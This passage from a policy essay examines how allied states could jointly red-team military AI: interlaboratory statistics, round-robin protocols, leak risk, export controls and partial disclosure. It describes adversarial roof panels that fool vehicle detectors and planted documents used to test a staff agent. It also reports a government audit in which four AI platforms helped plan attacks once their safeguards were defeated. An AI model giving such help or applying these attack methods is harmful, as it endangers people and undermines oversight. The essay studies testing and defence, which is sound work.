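where s_r is the variation between repeated runs in one laboratory, s_L the variation between laboratories, and s_R the total variation that somebody should expect when comparing single results from different laboratories.

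Suppose five allied laboratories attack A's model on the same 600 images. They follow the same protocol, which lets each red team design its own attack, and each laboratory runs the test three times. Their average robust accuracies are 62%, 61%, 60%, 60% and 52%, and repeated runs within a laboratory have a standard deviation of 1 point. The repeatability standard deviation, s_r, is then 1 point, the between-laboratory standard deviation, s_L, is about 4.0, and the reproducibility standard deviation, s_R, is about 4.1. Two single results should differ by more than 2.8 times the relevant standard deviation only about 5% of the time. That limit is 2.8 points within one laboratory (using s_r) but more than 11 points between two (using s_R). A laboratory that reported only its own repeatability would give B far too much confidence in its result.

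A study with five laboratories gives a poor estimate of how much results vary between laboratories. The true variation could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and with only the three AUKUS partners it could be more than six times the estimate. Organisers of such studies commonly recruit eight to 15 laboratories. NATO has enough members for this, but perhaps not enough with a skilled AI red team.

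ISO 13528 gives each laboratory a z-score:

z = (its result − the accepted value) / the standard deviation allowed

A z-score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, one between 2 and 3 above or below zero is a warning, and one further from zero calls for action. If the organisers use the median of 60% as the accepted value and 3 percentage points as the standard deviation, the fifth laboratory has a z-score of −2.7 and receives a warning.

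In robustness testing, a laboratory whose result is far from the others' may have the best red team, whereas in tests for lead in water it has probably made a mistake. Accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, so four laboratories can agree on 60% because they all missed the attack that a fifth found. The organisers can check this by confirming that the changes in the fifth laboratory's images are within the permitted limit and running the model on them. If the model mislabels the images, the fifth laboratory is right. A combined result should then count an image as robust only if the model labelled it correctly under every laboratory's attacks. The usual statistics are still useful for measuring disagreement, but allies should not treat the median as the true value.

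Chemists also send out samples whose content they already know. The verified network discussed earlier could serve much the same purpose for small images. Its proven robust accuracy is 32.24%, and known attacks have reduced its accuracy to 32.64%. A laboratory that reports 40% on the same test set has used too weak an attack, and one that reports 30% has probably changed pixels by more than the limit. Passing this check doesn't show that a laboratory can attack a vehicle detector well, but failing it would be a good reason to stop and repair the tools.

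### A round robin for A's vehicle model

In a round robin, several laboratories test the same item. Because A may be unwilling to give its real model to every ally, the first round could use a public detector that the allies train on unclassified vehicle images. The work could proceed in stages, each adding one or two sources of disagreement.

1. **Fixed inputs.** Every laboratory runs the same saved images, some of them already altered, through the same model. Nobody designs an attack. The labels should match almost perfectly, and a mismatch points to the version, the image processing or the hardware.
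2. **Fixed attack.** The laboratories run the same attack code with the same settings, five times each with different random starts. The spread now includes random sampling and any mistakes in following the instructions.
3. **Free attack.** Each red team designs its own attack under the same threat model, with the same number of days and the same computing budget. The increase in spread measures differences in skill and method.
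4. **Exchanged logs.** Each laboratory scores another's records without seeing the original score. Any difference comes from the scoring.
5. **A travelling target.** The same printed panels and nets go from one test range to the next. The first range tests them again at the end, because creases and fading could look like a difference between ranges.

The laboratories should send their results to the organiser before seeing anyone else's. Otherwise a team that finds 52% may doubt its result and report something closer to 60%. NATO's counter-drone ranges already exchange observers, which should make their methods more alike but does not measure the remaining difference.

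For B's staff agent, every laboratory would use the same planted documents and follow the joint protocol for containment and measurement. Before they start, the laboratories should jointly score several runs of each document, because the safety institutes found that people often disagreed about ambiguous cases.

The round robin's result would help B even when B reads a report from only one laboratory. In the earlier example, A's model found 150 of 200 vehicles, or 75%, against an enemy with a similar model, and B required 65%. The margin of error from sampling is about 6 points. If laboratories typically differ by another 4 points, the margin grows to about 10, and B's requirement is only just met. This assumes that the spread between laboratories in the round robin also applies to field tests, where it might well be larger.

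### Should allied scores agree at all?

One objection is that allies' scores ought to differ because their missions differ. If ally A flies over farmland in summer and ally B fights in towns in winter, a single shared score would suit neither. Tamponi and colleagues support the premise, arguing that a system may be robust in one context but not in another.

The objection is right about single scores, but allies can allow for different missions if they report results separately for each condition. Suppose the model finds 85% of disguised vehicles on farmland and 60% in towns. If 90% of state A's mission is over farmland and the rest is over towns, A should expect to find 82.5% of them. If only 20% of state B's mission is over farmland, B should expect 65%. This 17.5-point gap is real, and both states can calculate it from the same two results. If B's own laboratory then measures 52% for B's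 mission, terrain does not explain the whole difference, and the allies need to look for another cause, such as snow or a stronger attack.

Averages of this kind are less reliable when the enemy can choose where to fight. An enemy who learns that its panels work best in towns will put its launchers there, and A's 82.5% will be too optimistic. Each ally should therefore also look at results for the worst condition in which its forces might operate.

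Some national differences should remain. The op-ed in Eurasia Review separates the rules of engagement, which each state may set for itself, from the engineering question of whether a system follows the rules it is given. If State A's agent may request a drone flight and State B's may not, the two will behave differently in a joint test even though neither has failed. Testers need a record of each state's permissions to tell this difference from a fault.

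Tamponi and colleagues propose layered civil standards, with common terms and principles at the top, requirements for each field below them, and a shared collection of test methods that people can update. Allies could arrange their tests similarly, with every laboratory running a small common set under identical rules and then adding the terrain, weather and attackers that matter to its own forces. The common set would take time away from national tests, but it need not be large. In the example at the start, fewer than 200 shared images were enough to detect an eight-point gap between two laboratories.

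## Sharing weaknesses between allies

Even a small shared test reveals where each ally's model fails. Suppose ally A's red team has designed a roof panel that cuts the number of vehicles A's model finds to 96 of 200. Ally B should know this before it uses A's tracks to plan artillery fire, but an enemy who obtained the test report could print the panel.

Zhang and colleagues judged many attacks on military AI infeasible because the attacker would need to know so much about the target. A good robustness report contains much of that knowledge, so it would save an enemy who obtained it most of the work. The enemy may also be able to exploit the flaw for years, since A may not know how to repair it. The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* warns that making AI more resilient often reduces its performance, and that fixing one vulnerability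 may make others worse.

The risk grows with the number of governments that receive the report. If each has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with three recipients and 47% with all 31 other NATO members. If the enemy also has a 40% chance of finding the panel without a leak, sharing the report with three allies raises the total risk to about 44%, and sharing it with 31 raises it to about 68%. These figures are invented, but A clearly takes less risk if it tells only the allies who act on its tracks.

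B also does not need the whole report. It needs the 48% detection rate and the test conditions to decide how far to rely on the tracks, while the enemy mainly wants the pattern. What B needs would still help the enemy somewhat, because a table showing that the model copes with nets but not with panels would lead the enemy to try panels first.

### What stops allies from sharing

If country A shares a secret report with country B, A decides who may read it, and B normally needs A's consent to pass it to country C. Such decisions can go up to a head of government. Before he signed an AI partnership with Ukraine in August 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that the missile maker MBDA could release classified information on British components of the SCALP missile, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. The partnership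 includes "joint assurance" of AI, but under 10 Downing Street's legally non-binding *Joint Declaration of Intent*, each country keeps sovereignty over its data, and other allies receive the results only if both partners agree.

Suppliers own much of what an ally would need to examine. One pilot project under the partnership will use Ukrainian data and British technology to protect a British defence site. A report on the project's weaknesses would concern two governments and at least one company, and any of them might object to releasing it. A ministry that has bought only a licence to use a model may have no right to let an ally test the model by attacking it. The ministry should ask for that right before signing the contract, because afterwards the supplier has little reason to grant it.

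Export controls can cover technical information as well as equipment, so A may need a licence to send B a detailed description of an attack. The controls can also interrupt the tests. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes a letter of 12 June 2026 in which the US government required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The rule covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off worldwide.

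On 26 June the US government exempted certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5, and by 1 July it had lifted the controls. *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (IO+, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to agree, among other things, to coordinate its release procedures with the government. An allied laboratory partway through a month of tests would have lost its model for almost three weeks. If B's staff agent ran on the same model, B would have lost the agent too.

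Allies also have unequal access to new models. In September Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) its Mythos 5.1 model, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let the US government test new models first. A US official said in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. This precaution is sensible for the United States, but it means one ally learns a model's weaknesses before the others do.

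The restriction was brief, and the US administration had dropped its request by 11 October, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI published test results for two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, in December. But a commentary on British military AI in War on the Rocks points out that this access depends on trust and goodwill. If B plans to retest its agent after every update, it needs an agreement that guarantees access.

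### Who should run the tests?

Allies could each retest every system they receive, recognise each other's results, or set up a common body to test systems for all of them. The table assumes that each of NATO's 32 members supplies one system to all the others.

| | Every state retests | States recognise results | A common body tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test campaigns | 1,024 | 32 | 32, plus the cost of setting up the body |
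| Who receives the model | All 31 other states | No other state | One organisation |
| Who learns the exact weaknesses | Every state | The owner | The owner and the common body |
| Whom B has to trust | Its own red team | A's test centre | The body's staff and the states that direct it |

If each campaign takes 14 weeks, as the joint protocol for A's drone does, 1,024 campaigns would occupy about 276 red teams for a year, and 32 would occupy about nine. Most allies have far fewer skilled attackers than this would require. Retesting means B does not have to believe anything A claims, but it also gives every recipient a copy of the model, which is what an enemy would most like to steal.

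Recognising A's test results requires few resources and lets the model stay in A's hands, but A has an interest in good results, and its test centre may change after B has agreed to trust it. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes such a change at the US government's civilian centre for testing AI. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that its findings could be altered or muted, while others think that closer ties might bring it more prominence and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Nothing suggests that anyone has falsified a result, but an ally that relied on the centre would now have less evidence for judging its work.

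B could protect itself with spot checks. If A's reports seriously overstated robustness for one system in five, retesting five systems chosen at random would include at least one overstated system about 67% of the time. A would not know which systems B would choose, so it would have a reason to test all of them properly. B should also be able to suspend recognition if A's centre loses its independence or stops disclosing its methods.

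A common body would help small allies most, since many of them could not assemble a red team of their own. But it would keep records of the weaknesses in every member's systems in one place, and a single spy there could do more damage than one in any national centre. Members might also submit only the systems they expect to do well.

Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, accepts that joint test facilities may be the best technical choice, but she expects disputes over money and political coordination and proposes using existing agreements. At the time, the United States had bilateral test and evaluation agreements with 11 countries and a joint one with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. These let a country test jointly with another or use its test facilities and pay for each use. The United States may also post its staff to foreign facilities for cooperative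 projects.

Paying for each use avoids a long dispute over a shared budget. Stanley-Lockman adds that predictable performance in an unfamiliar testing environment gives allies better evidence than tests at home alone. Her proposal covers access to facilities but not how much of the results the host may see. For A's vehicle model, B would probably do best to accept A's results for ordinary images and standard attacks, and send its own red team to A's range for the tests that matter to B's artillery.

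### Telling an ally only part of the result

A could report only whether the model passes against each class of threat, such as an enemy with paint or one with a captured drone. If B requires the model to find 65% of vehicles and it finds 75%, B learns only that it passed. But if B can keep asking with different thresholds, it could halve the possible range each time and find the rate to within a percentage point in seven questions. Pass-or-fail results also discard information B could use, since models that find 66% and 95% of vehicles would both pass.

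Hidden test sets protect B's secrets as well as A's. Both states could inspect an isolated computer, then A would load its model and B would load its images. The computer would release only the agreed totals, and they would then destroy the drive. A would never see which enemy vehicles B has photographed, and B would never receive the model. However, a red team can't develop an adaptive attack this way, because it needs to see how the model responds to each attempt.

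For adaptive attacks, B's team could work inside A's secure facility, on A's computers, and take home only an approved summary. The model's weights stay with A, although B's team will remember the patterns that worked. A's computers will also record B's methods. If B fears that A might leak these methods or use them against B's systems, it may hold back its best attacks, and the test will then overstate the model's robustness. The two states could reduce this problem by agreeing on who may read the logs.

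Delayed release gives the owner time to repair a flaw or withdraw the system. GAO, the US audit office, used both a short delay and partial disclosure after testing whether four public AI platforms would help plan an attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that investigators got usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO finished its report on 16 October 2026 and published it on 18 November, without the prompts or the methods that defeated the safeguards. It also did not name individual platforms in the detailed findings.

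That report describes how quickly the safeguards failed but does not identify the product that failed worst. The omission mattered little in this case, since GAO agreed that it had run too few trials to compare the platforms. B has to decide whether to rely on one particular model, so it needs the model's name but not the methods.

A fixed delay before publication is a poor choice for attacks on AI, because a pattern that no longer fools one state's retrained model may still fool an ally's. Before publishing the pattern, the state should let its allies test it on their own models. It should release the details only when none of them is still vulnerable, even if that means keeping the pattern secret indefinitely. Meanwhile, the allies could exchange basic facts about failures in service. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS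 Pillar II* proposes incident reports for autonomous vessels that would not require states to disclose sensitive capabilities.

### Do common tests lead to common failures?

An ally might object that a shared benchmark makes all the models vulnerable to the same attack. If every state trains its model to resist the same twelve panels, an enemy who designs a thirteenth may defeat them all. B's drones would then be a poor backup for A's. Attacks already transfer between models, and those that beat Opus 4.5 in the public competition often worked on the other models too.

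Independent development does not prevent this, as the shared failures of Knight and Leveson's separately written programs showed. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Let p be the probability that a given disguise fools a model, and suppose it is the same for A's model and B's. Even if the two models fail independently on each disguise,

chance that both fail = (average of p)² + variance of p

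Suppose half of the disguises fool each of two models 35% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. Each model fails 20% of the time on average, but both fail together 6.25% of the time, rather than the 4% given by multiplying their averages. An enemy who knows which disguises work better will use only those, and both models will then fail together about 12% of the time.

A common benchmark could make allies' models more likely to fail together. Suppose allies A and B have each trained a model against the benchmark's twelve published panels, and a new panel fools each model half the time. If the failures are otherwise independent, it fools both 25% of the time. If B had also trained against private patterns, one of which resembled the new panel, its model might fail only 10% of the time, and both would fail together 5% of the time. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect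 for military models. Shared training images and suppliers may well matter more than a shared test.

A common test can also reveal shared failures before an enemy does. Suppose A's and B's models are tested on the same 200 images and each fails on 40. If the failures were unrelated, about eight images would defeat both models. If 25 do, B should not treat its drone as an independent check on A's. Separate national tests could not reveal this overlap. But a list of those 25 images would be dangerous, since it would help an enemy deceive both armies. The organisers could tell each state the number of shared failures and keep the images under the strictest secrecy.

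The best reply to the objection is to keep the shared test small and add private national ones. If each ally's private tests have a 10% chance of covering something like the enemy's next disguise, and five allies choose theirs independently, there is about a 41% chance that at least one ally's tests will cover it. The allies benefit only if they choose different attacks, instead of all downloading the same library, and if any ally that finds a serious weakness warns the others. A small state may be able to afford only the shared test.

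Diversity is also useful outside the models, because a panel that defeats every ally's vision model cannot stop a forward observer from reporting by radio. The Atlantic Council recommends that NATO rehearse using secondary systems for sending information and diversify its early-warning systems.

### Closer to Washington, or less dependent on it?

How much testing B does itself is also a political choice. Britain is moving closer to the United States. On 22 September 2026 Burnham announced a partnership between Britain's Defence Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the US defence department's AI office. The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* says the partnership aims to speed up "the delivery of trusted, interoperable capabilities that enhance deterrence". The British taskforce reports directly to the head of the armed forces, and the UK government's *New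 taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* says its leaders have "the authority to move quickly".

Two partners have a reason to recognise each other's test results if they want interoperable systems quickly. But the announced aim does not specify whose tests would make a system "trusted". Three days after the announcement, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the British institute might not get to test the two companies' new models. Britain was committing to closer military cooperation while its own testers risked losing access, even if only for a few weeks.

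The commentary in War on the Rocks accepts that Britain will keep relying on American technology, which brings benefits such as priority access to the most powerful models. It warns that the armed forces could lose a model they are using, a risk British politicians discuss as a "kill switch", or lack the information or access needed to evaluate it. It recommends safeguards including mandatory testing. Tinline (2026), in *UK’s armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, is more optimistic and argues that Britain can develop its own advanced capabilities without sacrificing the alliance.

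Other European governments put more weight on independence. After the American export order in June, a European Commission spokesperson said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty (Techzine, *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*). War on the Rocks reports that France is pursuing AI and cloud computing that it controls, although American companies offer greater scale and capability.

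A European model would let B run its tests whenever it wanted, protect B from another government's export order, and add some variety to the alliance's systems. But it might not be harder to deceive. Dziemian and colleagues found large differences in robustness between commercial models, so B could gain control over its model but be more vulnerable to attack.

The GLOBSEC US Foundation worries that NATO and the EU could develop military AI separately until their systems no longer work together. It says NATO gives priority to interoperability, while the EU wants sovereignty, industrial capacity and control over critical technologies. It calls the main risk "unmanaged decoupling" and expects the next two to three years to decide whether NATO and the EU develop a coherent system. It proposes a common governance baseline that lets each organisation keep its own mandate.

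Common rules for adversarial testing are a realistic goal. Most NATO members also belong to the EU, and few of their suppliers could afford to have the same model tested twice under incompatible rules. A state that wants to own its model can still accept a shared description of the attacker and a shared scoring rule. States are more likely to disagree about who controls the hidden test images and who may see the results.

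### When an attack damages the alliance itself

Successful deception could harm relations between allies even if it destroyed nothing. The British foreign ministry commissioned RAND Europe to study this risk, and RAND published the results in September 2026 as *Adversarial artificial intelligence*. The study analysed five scenarios in which attackers interfere with AI in armed forces or critical infrastructure. According to RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, it found that vulnerability to such attacks, even if only perceived, undermines the credibility of British defence with allies as well as adversaries. It also found that attacks are hard to attribute or to distinguish from ordinary malfunctions, which can lead to miscalculation and mistrust.

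These findings come from scenarios, so they show how trust could break down but not how likely that is. They also suggest a reason for secrecy, because a state that admits a weakness may look unreliable even if nobody ever exploits it, although staying silent can do more harm when the system fails.

Suppose A's drone misses a launcher that then fires on B's troops. Without a panel, the model misses 10% of launchers. With one, it misses 52%, and 20% of launchers carry panels. The chance that the missed launcher carried a panel is then

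0.2 × 0.52 / (0.2 × 0.52 + 0.8 × 0.10) ≈ 57%

The chance that a panel caused the miss is lower, at about 46%, because the model would have missed some of those launchers anyway. If A had concealed the weakness, B would assume that the model missed 10% of launchers with or without a panel, and would put the chance that the launcher carried one at only 20%. B would probably blame A's engineers, and would be angrier if it later learned that A had known about the panel. Even if A had disclosed the weakness, B would need the drone's recordings and a joint investigation to establish what had happened.

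RAND recommends reviews after serious incidents, fallback options for military AI, and better sharing of information with allies about threats, incidents, new techniques and the difficulty of attribution. It also wants governments to set clear red lines and open channels of communication with adversaries. For example, an agreement between A and B could require A to warn B of a suspected attack within hours and hand over the recordings within days. A could keep the exact panel pattern secret until both states had checked their models against it.
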